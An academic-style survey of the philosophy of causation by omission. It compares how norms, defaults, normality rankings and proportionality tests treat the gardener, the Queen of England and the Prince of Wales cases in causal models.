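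One advantage of nearness is that it need not depend on what anyone thinks. Bernstein relies on Lewis's measure, which ranks worlds largely by how much of their space and time matches the actual world. But a small physical change can be one that nobody would consider. Suppose a water main runs under the flower bed, and a hairline crack in it would have kept the soil moist. A world with the crack is very close to ours, so the pipe's not leaking was causally salient. In one of Bernstein's own examples, Suzy will die unless she gets a sudden dose of electrolytes. Billy, who does not know this, considers pouring salt into her drink as a mean joke but decides not to. Bernstein uses the case to show that he can come close to saving her without being responsible for her death. By Bernstein's definition, his restraint is still an omission that is salient to the death.

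Bernstein (2016) later raises the opposite problem in *Omission Impossible*, where she argues that even a failure to do something impossible can play a causal role. For example, if a mathematician had proved that 2 + 2 = 5, the textbooks would have changed. If Bernstein is right, either an omission can play a causal role even when the omitted act happens in no nearby possible world, or some impossible worlds have to count as near.

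Norms give the right answers in the table, at least if the comatose gardener's absence is a cause. But people who limit causation to serious possibilities usually hope to avoid norms, and if "serious" means "supposed to happen", the proposal adds little to McGrath's analysis. Norms also affect which possibilities people consider in cases that have little to do with omissions. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe imagines Samantha, whose genes lead to her illiteracy only because her society is racist. He suggests that people think about what would happen in a society without racism, even if they believe such a society is improbable. They see that the genes would no longer lead to illiteracy there, so they become reluctant to call the genes the cause.

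Whether "serious" can be defined without causal notions matters more to some theories than to others. Lewis wanted to define causation without causal notions, so he could not allow "serious" to mean "something the person could easily have brought about". Bernstein's talk of physical barriers raises the same difficulty, since a barrier is something that would prevent an action. Woodward's theory is based on interventions, which are themselves a kind of cause, so he isn't trying to eliminate causal notions. Marcellesi suggests that limiting interventions to those in the most similar worlds might work for Woodward, but it would bring laws of nature into the theory.

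Hitchcock claims only that his account of active routes needs no causal notions if Lewis's account of counterfactuals needs none. His rule about remote possibilities refers instead to the possibilities we are willing to take seriously.

### Serious to whom

Hitchcock twice asks his readers whether they had considered a possibility before he mentioned it. This is a good test of whether a possibility is natural, but it isn't enough to determine which possibilities are serious. No one was thinking about the Queen's visit until philosophers started discussing it. If thinking of a possibility made it serious, they would have made her a cause by writing about her. A serious possibility therefore has to be one that *deserves* consideration, and the account needs a standard for deciding which ones do.

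Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of which possibilities to take seriously is "subjective" and depends partly on what the model is for, but they think it should be possible to give good guidelines. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) takes what it calls preliminary steps towards principles for choosing variables, and concludes that far more work is needed. McDonald, in *Actual Causation*, argues that we need a theory of when a causal model is apt before we can use models to decide what caused what.

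If the choice depends on the person making it, two people could agree about everything that happened and would have happened, yet disagree about whether the Queen was a cause, without either being wrong. Bernstein accepts a limited version of this for salience. She imagines contexts in which Obama's failure to check the plane is salient, such as one in which each president secretly has to do one safety check per term. But that story changes Obama's situation as well as the conversation, so it shows only that salience depends on the facts. A better test would keep the facts fixed and change only the speaker, to see whether salience changes too.

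Michael Strevens objects that Woodward's theory makes facts about causation relative to an individual's perspective, because whether X causes Y depends on which variables one includes. McCain, who defends Woodward, describes the exchange. Woodward replies, roughly, that a cause relative to some set of variables is a cause without qualification. Two people with different models may notice different causes, but a cause in one person's model is still a cause even if the other person's model omits it.

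On this reply, the Queen's omission is a cause of the flowers' death without qualification, because it is a cause relative to any set of variables that includes W2. To avoid this result, Woodward has to limit which sets are allowed before asking whether her omission is a cause relative to any of them. If that limit depends on what a particular person takes seriously, causation becomes relative again. Hitchcock's definition has the same structure, since it requires an active route in only one appropriate model. If one person may reasonably include the Queen's visit in a model, her omission is a cause for everybody, unless what counts as appropriate also varies from person to person.

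Hitchcock's remarks about Lewis suggest a way to limit the role of our interests. He says the truth of counterfactuals may be objective, while our sense of which possibilities are too distant affects whether we describe the pattern of counterfactuals by saying "c causes e". Our interests would then not affect what would have happened if the Queen had come. On this reading, however, he and Lewis's egalitarian agree about how the death depended on the Queen, and disagree only about whether to call that dependence causation.

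Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation, because events can be connected in many ways. He does not object to calling causation objective. There might then be a broad relation that connects the Queen's omission to the flowers' death and a narrower one that does not, both of them objective. Claim (2) would be true of the broad relation and claim (4) of the narrow one, so they would no longer conflict. But anyone who asks whether the Queen caused the death would have to say which relation they mean, and a defender of the narrow one would still have to explain how close a possibility must be to count.

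## Default and deviant values in causal models

Someone who counts the Queen as a cause and someone who does not can agree on every equation in a causal model. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore add to the model a statement of what is normal. In the simplest version, each variable's normal value is its default, and any other value is deviant. For example, the gardener's default might be to water the flowers, and the Queen's might be not to water them. The flowers' death still depends on both omissions, but only the gardener's is deviant, so a definition of causation can treat the two differently.

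Default and deviant values were added to causal models mainly because of pairs of cases that have the same equations and the same values, yet lead people to give opposite answers about what caused what. The Queen of England problem was less important to this change.

### Two rocks and an antidote

Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks now hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have shattered it. Let S and B be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let E be 1 if the bottle shatters:

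E = max(S, B)

All three variables are 1. This case has the same form as the one in which two assassins fire together. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore counts Suzy's throw as a cause, since the shattering depends on it under the contingency that Billy does not throw.

The second case, which Hitchcock calls "bogus prevention", comes from the philosopher Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralised the poison if there had been any, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let N be 1 if the assassin holds back, A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim lives:

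V = max(N, A)

Again all three variables are 1. Under the contingency that the assassin poisons the coffee, the victim lives if the bodyguard adds the antidote and dies otherwise. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, for the same reason it counts Suzy's throw. But the coffee contained no poison, and most people would say the antidote did not save anyone.

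The two models differ only in the names of their variables, so a definition that uses only equations and values cannot count the throw as a cause without also counting the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. Halpern's modified definition has the same problem, because it counts each throw as part of a cause of the shattering and so also counts the antidote as part of a cause of the survival.

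With the gardener and the Queen, as Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, points out, the symmetry is inside a single model. Let G and Q be 1 if the gardener and the Queen water the flowers, and leave everyone else out:

D = (1 − G) × (1 − Q)

As in the larger model, the two omissions are interchangeable, so a definition that uses only equations and values must count both as causes or neither.

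### Starting from a normal week

Lewis's test starts from what actually happened and changes one thing. Peter Menzies objected that this test counts having lungs, as well as smoking, as a cause of a smoker's lung cancer. His own approach starts from how things normally go. Roughly, C makes a difference to E if E happens in the most normal worlds with C but not in the most normal worlds without C.

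In the most normal week, the gardener waters the flowers and the Queen does not. If we change only what the gardener does, the flowers die, so his omission makes a difference. But in the most normal worlds where the Queen doesn't water the flowers, the gardener does and they live, so her omission is not a cause of their death.

This approach changes the logic of counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's rule makes any conditional true if both of its halves are actually true. The Queen did stay away and the flowers did die, so Lewis's rule makes it true that if she stayed away, they would die. Menzies's test excludes her as a cause only because this conditional is false when evaluated in the most normal worlds.

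Starting from a normal week also causes trouble when an outcome needs two abnormal conditions. Suppose the flowers would have survived ordinary weather without watering, but the gardener failed to water them during a freak heatwave and they died. The flowers live in a week that is normal apart from the heat, because the gardener waters them, and in a week that is normal apart from his failure, because the weather is mild. If we test the conditions one at a time, neither is a cause. Menzies could treat the heatwave as part of the setting, but then it could not be a cause.

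Kaiserman proposes a simpler test that avoids this difficulty. One event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred if a default event had replaced the first, with everything else unchanged. The default event is the highest-ranked of a set of mutually incompatible events that could have happened, including the one that did. The flowers would have lived if mild weather had replaced the heatwave, or if watering had replaced whatever the gardener was doing, so both the heatwave and what the gardener did are causes. Adding more distractions for the gardener makes no difference, because watering ranks above them all. For the Queen, the highest-ranked event is some ordinary royal activity, and the flowers would still have died if she had done that, so what she did is not a cause.

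### Self-contained networks

Hitchcock keeps Lewis's conditionals unchanged and uses defaults to sort cases of dependence into kinds. He defines a variable's default value as the one we would expect if we had no information about intervening causes, which is often a state that persists by itself. In everyday thinking, people stay alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist, who knows how much work a body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default. In a model of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays dead. Hitchcock's rules of thumb are that temporary events and actions that need voluntary movement are usually deviant.

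Hitchcock's theory rests on the idea that default values alone never produce a deviant one. A network consists of two variables, X and Y, and every variable on the routes from X to Y. With everything outside the network held at its actual value, the network is self-contained if each variable after X takes a default value whenever the variables in the network that directly determine it take default values. He claims that in a self-contained network, we are strongly inclined to call X a cause of Y if Y depends on X, and to deny it if Y does not.

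Hitchcock's principle treats the antidote case differently from the rock-throwing case. If the bodyguard had followed the default and added nothing, the victim would still have lived, which is also the default, so the network connecting the antidote to the survival is self-contained. The survival does not depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. If Suzy had followed the default and not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered because of Billy's rock. The network connecting her throw to the shattering is therefore not self-contained, and the principle does not apply to it. Hitchcock can then use a definition like Halpern and Pearl's, which counts her throw as a cause.

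Hitchcock treats omissions differently. In one of his examples, an assassin poisons the victim's coffee and a bodyguard who has an antidote withholds it. The death depends on what both of them did, but withholding the antidote would not have killed the victim without the poison. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on the omission "parasitic dependence", meaning dependence in a network that is not self-contained, and he declines to say whether it is causation.

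By his rules of thumb, not watering is the default for both the gardener and the Queen, since it requires no movement. When either takes that default value, the flowers die because the weather is hot and the other person does not water them. So the flowers' death depends on each omission only parasitically. This explains well why the omissions seem to differ from the heat, but it does not distinguish the gardener's omission from the Queen's.

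The gardener would differ from the Queen if his default were watering the flowers. Hitchcock gives this some support, because he does not always take the default to be an absence. In another example, he takes the default to be that the victim's digestive system works normally, and a gardener's weekly round could also be an ongoing process. If the gardener had kept to his round, the flowers would have lived, so with watering as the default his network is self-contained. He is then a cause, because the flowers' death depends on his omission. Their death still depends only parasitically on the Queen's omission.

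But a gardener who promised to come for the first time this week has no routine, and the promise alone doesn't make him come. To count him as a cause, we would have to let "default" mean what is supposed to happen, which is McGrath's notion of the normal and not Hitchcock's definition of "default".

The principle also gives a doubtful answer when two people prevent the same thing. If two bodyguards each put enough antidote into poisoned coffee, the principle implies that neither saved the victim. Hitchcock concedes that this may seem wrong. He suggests a more detailed model, in which the first antidote to reach the coffee saves the victim.

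### Ranking worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock rank complete worlds instead of labelling only single values. A world assigns a value to every variable in the model, and these values need not satisfy the model's equations. Halpern and Hitchcock write s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′, and s ≻ s′ when s is strictly more normal. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Some worlds may be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

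They then add one requirement to Halpern and Pearl's definition. Suppose we test whether X = x is a cause by changing X to x′ under the contingency that some other variables W have the values w. If this removes the outcome, the resulting world is a witness for X = x. The witness must now satisfy:

s(X = x′, W = w) ⪰ s(actual)

X = x is a cause of an outcome only if some world at least as normal as the actual one shows that the outcome depends on X = x.

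The ranking usually follows from which values are typical. If some variables take more typical values in s than in s′, and none take less typical ones, then s ≻ s′. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that any value the equations derive from typical values is itself typical.

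In the case of the rocks, the witness for Suzy's throw is the world in which nobody throws. If people do not typically throw rocks at bottles, that world is more normal than the actual one, so her throw is a cause. The witness for the antidote is the world in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds nothing. Poisoning someone is less typical than not doing so, but adding nothing is more typical than adding an antidote, so this world and the actual one are incomparable in normality, and the antidote is not a cause.

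For the flowers, it is typical that the gardener waters them, because he promised to, and that the Queen does not. Three worlds matter:

| World | G | Q | D | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | The actual week |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | Witness for the gardener's omission |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Witness for the Queen's omission |

World b differs from a in that the gardener's conduct is more typical, so b ≻ a and the gardener's witness meets the requirement. World c differs from a in that the Queen's conduct is less typical, so a ≻ c and her witness fails it. She has no other witness, because with the gardener watering the flowers as part of the contingency, they would live even if she stayed away, which Halpern and Pearl's clause (b) forbids. The gardener's omission is therefore a cause, and the Queen's is not.

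The theory preserves claim (3). Halpern and Hitchcock stress that the ranking does not affect which counterfactuals are true, so it is still true that the flowers would have lived if the Queen had watered them. Claim (2) is false on this theory, because the death depends on her omission but she did not cause it.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) applies an earlier version of the idea to Billy, the hospital patient whom none of 100 doctors treats. A world in which Billy's own doctor treats him is more normal than the actual one, so his doctor's omission is a cause and the other 99 doctors' omissions are not. The modeller no longer has to leave those 99 doctors out of the model to get this result.

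### Better and worse causes

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade causes. They grade each cause by its most normal witness, and expect people to be readier to call something a cause if its best witness is more normal than those of its rivals. This fits what Sytsma, Livengood and Rose found when they repeated the experiment about the professor and the administrative assistant who both took pens. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the professor, who broke a rule, an average rating of 4.05 as a cause of the problem, and the assistant 2.51. When the rules allowed both to take pens, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the rule for assistants had not changed. Halpern and Hitchcock infer that people judge causes partly by comparing them.

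Grading causes also helps with long causal chains. In the Irish case *Regina v. Faulkner* (1877), a match set fire to a cask of rum, the ship burned, the insurer lost heavily, and one of its executives killed himself. The court held that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death. The match could lead to the suicide only if there was rum nearby, other flammable material, an insurance policy and an unstable executive, all of which Halpern and Hitchcock take to be untypical. The insurer's loss could lead to the suicide with only the unstable executive, so it has a more normal witness and is a better cause.

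By changing the ranking, Halpern and Hitchcock can also represent other philosophers' views about omissions. Their example has a neighbour and hot weather, and the flowers die only if it is hot and the neighbour does not water them. The results depend on how normal it would be for the neighbour to water the flowers:

| View | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | The week with watering is less normal than the actual week | Only the heat is a cause |
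| Omissions have a secondary status (Dowe, Hall) | The week with watering is at least as normal as the actual week, but less normal than a cool week | Both are causes, and the heat is the better one |
| Omissions are full causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | The week with watering is about as normal as a cool week, and at least as normal as the actual week | Both are about equally good causes, and so are the omissions of all the other neighbours |
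| It depends on norms (McGrath) | The week with watering is at least as normal as the actual week only if the neighbour was supposed to water | The omission is a cause only if there was such a norm |

Fischer doubts that this is what the philosophers disagree about. Moore does not think that absences are generally more normal than events. People breathe more often than they hold their breath, and the law sometimes requires us to help someone in danger. Beebee and Moore exclude omissions because of what they think causation is, so a ranking can match their answers without capturing their reasons. Halpern and Hitchcock see a further problem with always treating absences as normal, since it is unclear whether holding one's breath is an action or an omission.

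### When the gardener keeps his promise

Suppose the gardener does water the flowers, and they survive the week. His watering surely helped cause their survival. Let L be 1 if they live, so L = max(G, Q), with G = 1 and Q = 0. The only witness that could show his watering to be a cause is the world in which he breaks his promise and they die. That world is less normal than the actual one, so his watering is not a cause by Halpern and Hitchcock's definition. The promise that makes his failure to water a cause of the flowers' death also prevents his watering from counting as a cause of their survival.

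Kaiserman's test gives the same result, because watering is already the highest-ranked thing the gardener could have done. The other two approaches do better. In Menzies's test, the flowers live in the most normal worlds where the gardener waters them and die in the most normal worlds where he does not. In Hitchcock's, if watering is the gardener's default, it leads to the flowers' default state, being alive, so the network is self-contained and their survival depends on him.

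| Test | Gardener's omission, when the flowers die | Queen's omission, when the flowers die | Gardener's watering, when the flowers live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Kaiserman | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Hitchcock, with watering as the gardener's default | Cause | Parasitic dependence | Cause |
| Halpern and Hitchcock | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

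A referee raised a general form of this worry with Halpern and Hitchcock, that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. They reply that the equations already record everything an outcome depends on, and that the considerations people use to select causes also help define what a cause is. This is plausible for the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match, but less so for the gardener's watering, which is the first thing anyone would mention if asked how the flowers survived the heat. If Halpern and Hitchcock dropped the requirement on witnesses and kept only the grades, the gardener's watering would be a cause, but so would the Queen's omission, with a low grade.

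Another difficulty arises when standards conflict. Larry the liar promised to water Alice's plant, which makes his watering it typical by one standard, but he always breaks his promises, which makes it atypical by another. Unless one standard outweighs the other, the world in which he waters the plant cannot be ranked against the actual one, so his omission is not a cause. McGrath avoids this because she lets a single standard suffice. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar neighbour whom everyone knows is unreliable. They suspect that he may be no less to blame, but that people will call him less of a cause and give the owner some causal responsibility for choosing him. They leave the right ranking to experiments and ethics.

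### Cause without default

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject all these additions in *Cause without Default* (2017). According to their abstract on PhilPeople, defaults bring in unclear notions with too few constraints, do not solve the problems they were meant to solve, and do not fit the most plausible psychological account of how norms affect thinking in general.

They complain that "normal" is unclear because it covers many standards that can conflict, as Larry's case shows. Fischer quotes them as saying that defaults come close to "a free parameter", which lets theorists set them to get the result they want. The table of four views of omissions illustrates this, since the same framework produces every answer. Halpern and Hitchcock consider this flexibility an advantage because they want to represent disagreements, not settle them. They add that people can defend or criticise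 a ranking, as a lawyer would have to in court. But a ranking chosen because it excludes the Queen is no evidence that she is not a cause. To provide evidence, it must rest on facts that we can establish before asking what caused the death, such as who made the promise. Halpern and Hitchcock make a similar point about their pen example, where a rule such as "don't cause problems" would be no use because we would have to know who caused the problem to tell who broke the rule.

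Blanchard and Schaffer also argue that when two cases seem to share a model, at least one of the models is badly built. The antidote supports them. Let P be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, and add a variable K for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

K = P × A
V = max(1 − P, K)

The actual values are P = 0, A = 1, K = 0 and V = 1. The victim's survival depends on the antidote only when we suppose that P = 1. But clause (b) of Halpern and Pearl's definition requires the victim to survive in that case even if we reset K to its actual value of 0, and then V = max(0, 0) = 0. So the antidote is not a cause, and we can show this without any assumption about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock mention this solution themselves and call it "arguably preferable".

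Adding a variable also works in cases where the normality ranking fails. Suppose frost usually comes in April and the gardener usually forgets to cover the seedlings. This year he covers them, but no frost comes, and they live. The witness for the cover is a world in which frost comes and he forgets, both of which are more typical than what actually happened. Halpern and Hitchcock's definition therefore counts the cover as a cause of the seedlings' survival, although there was no frost to keep out. If we add a variable for whether the cover keeps out any frost, the cover is no longer a cause, by the same reasoning as with the antidote. Francesco Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also criticises the case for adding a normality ranking.

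Adding detail does not stop the Queen from counting as a cause, because the death still depends on her omission. Blanchard and Schaffer therefore exclude her with a rule Hitchcock also uses, that a model should leave out possibilities we do not take seriously. Fischer quotes them as saying that no good model includes anything as ridiculous as the Queen turning up with a watering can for "random acts of gardening".

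Fischer accepts their treatment of the matching models but replies that this rule is no clearer than the defaults. Someone might have the odd belief that the Queen is in charge of the flowers and that the gardener is not supposed to touch them. Under the rule, that person should build a model in which only the Queen's omission can matter, so the odd belief would affect the model itself and not just the judgment about causes. Fischer concludes that if some unclear element is unavoidable, it is better to put it in the defaults.

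McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, which is another reason to doubt that the choice of model can be neutral. If the model leaves out the Queen, its equation is D = 1 − G, which implies that the flowers die whenever the gardener does not come. That is true only if we ignore the possibilities in which somebody else waters them. So the modeller has to decide whether the Queen's visit counts as a possibility before judging whether the smaller model is accurate.

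Fischer also thinks defaults are useful when people disagree. Suppose the owner says that the gardener caused the flowers' death, and the gardener denies it because his contract had ended. They agree about what would have happened if he had watered the flowers. If they share a model but use different defaults, they clearly disagree about the contract. If each instead leaves out the possibilities they do not take seriously, their models differ, and they seem to disagree about what the flowers' survival depended on. Fischer's own example is a dispute over whether rescue missions in the Mediterranean contributed to a rise in migrants' deaths. This is a good argument for using defaults to describe disputes, but it does not show that defaults are part of causation.

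Blanchard and Schaffer attribute the remaining influence of norms to a bias toward what comes to mind most easily, which interferes with people's use of a norm-free concept of causation. The evidence does not clearly support either side. In experiments reported in *Following the FAD*, Halpern and Pearl's theory, Hitchcock's, and Halpern and Hitchcock's all failed to match ordinary judgments about several versions of a simple story. The paper proposes a repair for the two theories that use normality, based on the idea that calling someone a cause assigns them responsibility. Blanchard (2021) later wrote in *Invariance and Causation by Absence* that how much normality contributes to judgments about absences is an empirical question. He also mentions invariance, which is how well a causal relationship holds up when circumstances change.

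### More recent definitions

Philosophers have kept looking for a better definition of causation, mostly because of preemption and overdetermination. Dmitri Gallow's 2021 theory still uses defaults. His earlier paper, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, also includes a list of default and deviant values in every causal model. On his theory, roughly, a cause passes deviant behaviour on to its effect. If the Queen's default is staying away, she has no deviant behaviour to pass on, and the gardener does only if his default is watering. So the theory can exclude the Queen and not the gardener, but only because of the defaults assigned to them.

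Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, argues that a theory of causation needs something like the distinction between default and deviant values, using the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, the United States planned an invasion in response, and Khrushchev then negotiated a deal that averted it. Few people would say that putting the missiles there averted the invasion, since the missiles were the reason the United States planned to invade.

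Andreas and Guenther (2022) take a different approach, and its first version doesn't use defaults. They remove the model's information about whether the effect occurs, keep the equations, and then set the candidate cause to its actual value. If the effect follows, the candidate is a cause. In the two-rock case, we can remove all the information about who threw. Setting S to 1 then makes E equal to 1 whether or not Billy threw, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The antidote also counts as a cause, since setting A to 1 makes V equal to 1.

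In the flower example, we keep the information that the gardener did not come and remove the information about the Queen. The model then leaves open whether the flowers die, and setting Q to 0 implies that they do. The Queen is therefore a cause, just as the gardener is. In their later paper *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther discuss normality at length and call Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own.

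Sander Beckers combines Wright's NESS test with a condition that the cause must make a difference. The Queen's omission meets both requirements, since it passes the NESS test and her watering the flowers would not have helped to kill them. His definition therefore counts her omission as a cause too.

*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) describes Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking as a way to extend a given definition of causation by disallowing worlds less normal than the actual one, and Halpern and Hitchcock describe it the same way. If we add the ranking to a definition like Beckers's, the Queen's failure to water the flowers is no longer a cause. She makes a difference only in the world where she waters them, and that world is less normal than the actual one. For the same reason, the gardener's watering would not be a cause in a week when the flowers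 live.

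## Limits that do not appeal to norms

Accounts based on norms, defaults or serious possibilities exclude the Queen because her watering the plants was not supposed to happen or could not easily have happened. Some philosophers instead propose limits based on the candidate causes themselves, such as requiring a cause to have the right amount of detail for its effect, or an absence to depend on some material thing. These limits would avoid Beebee's objection that human norms cannot determine what causes what. To solve the puzzle, they must exclude the Queen's failure to water the plants but still count the gardener's failure as a cause.

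### The right amount of detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. In his example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things of any shade, sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet is too specific to be the cause, because she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Its being coloured is too general, because she would have ignored a blue one. Its being red is proportional to her pecking.

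Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, states the test in terms of how much it takes for an event to occur. It takes less for the triangle to be red than for it to be scarlet, so its being red is a weakening of its being scarlet, and its being scarlet is a strengthening of its being red. A proportional cause must meet two conditions:

- x is required for y if, for every weakening of x, y would not have occurred had the weakening occurred without x.
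- x is enough for y if, for every strengthening of x, y would still have occurred had x occurred without the strengthening.

The triangle's being scarlet was not required for the peck, and its being coloured was not enough.

Dowe applied the idea to omissions in 2010. Bernstein, in *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions*, explains that he compared several properties of the dead plant:

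| Property of the plant | Could the plant have had this property and lived? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not watered by the gardener while humming | Yes, if the gardener had watered it in silence | Not enough |
| Not watered by the gardener | Yes, if the Queen had watered it | Not enough |
| Received no water | No | The cause |
| Received no substance at all | No, but it would also have died if it had received only apple juice | Not required |

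The Queen's failure to water the plant is too general to be the cause, for the same reason as the gardener's. "Not watered by the Queen" is less specific than "received no water", even though it names a person, because it can be true when somebody else waters the plant.

The gardener's omission is too general in the same way, and Dowe admits that his proposal excludes it. This is less of a problem for him than it would be for most philosophers, because he already denies that omissions are literally causes. But the proposal excludes too much for anyone who wants to count the gardener's omission as a cause.

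### Being not blue

Yablo based his theory on the relation between a general property, such as being blue, and more specific versions of it, such as being aqua. Bernstein's first objection is that negative properties do not stand in this relation. She lists four features of the relation and looks for each of them in "not aqua" and "not blue":

| Feature | Aqua and blue | Not aqua and not blue |
|---|---|---|
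| Entailment | Whatever is aqua is blue | Reversed: whatever is not blue is not aqua |
| Greater detail | Being aqua is a more detailed way of being blue | Neither is a more detailed way of being the other |
| Resemblance | Two aqua things are more alike in colour than two blue things need be | Two things that are not aqua need not be alike at all |
| Exclusion | Nothing can be aqua and turquoise in the same place at once | A thing can easily be neither |

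One could argue that "not blue" is a more detailed property than "not aqua". If a friend asks for paint that isn't aqua and complains when she gets turquoise, she should have been more specific and asked for paint that wasn't blue. Bernstein answers that the added detail has to be relevant. The number 17 is not blue, but being the number 17 isn't a detailed way of being not blue, because it has nothing to do with colour. Entailment alone doesn't make one property a more specific version of another, since being tall entails being self-identical but isn't a specific way of being self-identical.

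This objection is stronger against Yablo's original formulation than against the general idea. Touborg's version requires only that one event take more to occur than another, and it clearly takes more for nobody to water the plant than for the gardener not to water it.

Bernstein also objects that Dowe has answered a different question, and this objection is harder to avoid. The Queen of England problem is about who belongs in the blank in "If ___ had not failed to water the plant, it would have lived". The gardener, the Queen and everyone else fit equally well, and all their failures are at the same level of detail. Dowe compares properties at different levels of detail, so he never has to choose between people.

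The cause Dowe finds is also a property of the plant. Bernstein imagines a man who stops breathing while a bystander who knows the Heimlich manoeuvre does nothing. By Dowe's method, the cause of death is the victim's property of having had no pressure on his airway, and the bystander causes nothing. She considers this disastrous for theories of moral responsibility. A defender could say that the bystander caused the victim to have that property, just as the gardener caused the plant to receive no water. But by the same reasoning the Queen also caused the plant to receive no water, since it would have received water if she had come.

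### Keeping other people fixed

The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* suggests a way to count the gardener's omission as a cause again. We can ask whether it was enough for the plant's death given certain background conditions, rather than regardless of what anyone else did. If these conditions include the fact that nobody except the gardener waters the plant, his omission is enough. The Queen's is not, because the gardener might still water it.

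But the result depends entirely on which background conditions we hold fixed. If we hold fixed that everyone other than the Queen fails to water the plant, her omission is enough for it to die and the gardener's is not. The survey acknowledges that the important task is to find a principled account of background conditions. Such an account would have to explain why the gardener's conduct may vary and the Queen's may not, which is the original puzzle.

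Touborg relativises the test in another way, because strict proportionality rejects many ordinary claims besides those about gardeners. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but any other lethal poison would also have killed him, so his drinking hemlock was not required for his death. Touborg therefore makes causation relative to a set of events that the conversation supplies. If the set does not include the weaker event of Socrates drinking some lethal poison, his drinking hemlock has no competitor and passes the test. Listeners usually choose a set that makes the speaker's claim true, just as someone who hears "My sister is picking me up" assumes that the speaker has a sister.

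The same method can be used to defend causal claims about omissions. Suppose Billy promises to water Suzy's flowers and does not. If the set leaves out the stronger event of the flowers receiving no water from anyone, Billy's failure counts as enough for their death. But the Queen's failure also counts as enough with the same set, and listeners could accommodate a speaker who names her just as readily. This does not refute Touborg, who treats proportionality as only a necessary condition for causation, but it means that some other condition has to exclude the Queen.

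### The Prince of Wales and the biscuit

Sartorio's Prince, who ate a biscuit instead of watering a plant as he had promised, belongs to a related puzzle that she introduced in 2010, the Prince of Wales problem. In the two examples that Weslake adapts from her, the plant dies and the Prince also gets a stomach ache. The examples differ in what would have happened otherwise:

- In Example 1, if he had not eaten the biscuit, he would have watered the plant and had no stomach ache.
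- In Example 2, without the biscuit he would have taken a cold walk, which would also have given him a stomach ache. He would have had no ache if he had gone to the theatre or watered the plant.

Sartorio's judgments about four causal claims do not match the pattern of dependence:

| Claim | Does the outcome depend on it? | Sartorio's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| In Example 1, his failure to water the plant caused its death | Yes | True |
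| In Example 1, his eating the biscuit caused the plant's death | Yes | False |
| In Example 2, his eating the biscuit caused his stomach ache | No | True |
| In Example 2, his failure to water the plant caused his stomach ache | Yes | False |

If dependence is enough for causation, eating a biscuit can kill a plant and neglecting a plant can cause a stomach ache. Sartorio calls these the problems of unwanted positive causes and unwanted negative causes.

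The Prince's stomach ache is a problem for several of the attempts to exclude the Queen. He had promised to water the plant, so his failure to do so was abnormal, and he could easily have done it. If a theory's only test is whether the omission was abnormal, or whether the alternative was a serious possibility, then his failure to water the plant counts as a cause of his stomach ache. McGrath can give a better answer, because watering a plant is not a normal way to prevent a stomach ache.

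### Sufficient and needed

Proportionality seems to explain all four judgments. The plant would have died whatever the Prince had done instead of watering it, so eating the biscuit is too specific to have caused its death. The ache depended on what he did instead, so his failure to water the plant is too general to have caused the ache. Sartorio considered a way to make this idea precise. Weslake formulates it using pairs of events or omissions in which the general one occurs because the specific one does, as when the Prince fails to water the plant by eating a biscuit.

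- A general event is sufficient for an effect if, for every more specific event, the effect would still have occurred had the general event occurred without the specific one.
- A specific event is needed for an effect if, for every more general event, the effect would not have occurred had the general event occurred without the specific one.

Under the revised principle, C causes E if E depends on C, nothing less specific than C is sufficient for E, and nothing more specific than C is needed for E.

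In Example 1, the plant would still have died if the Prince had neither watered it nor eaten a biscuit. His failure to water it is therefore sufficient for the plant's death, and the principle no longer counts eating the biscuit as a cause.

In Example 2, proportionality would exclude the failure to water the plant only if the biscuit were needed for the ache. But if the Prince had neither watered the plant nor eaten the biscuit, he would have gone for his walk and had the ache anyway. The biscuit was not needed, so proportionality still counts his failure to water the plant as a cause of his stomach ache. Sartorio concluded that proportionality does not solve the problem.

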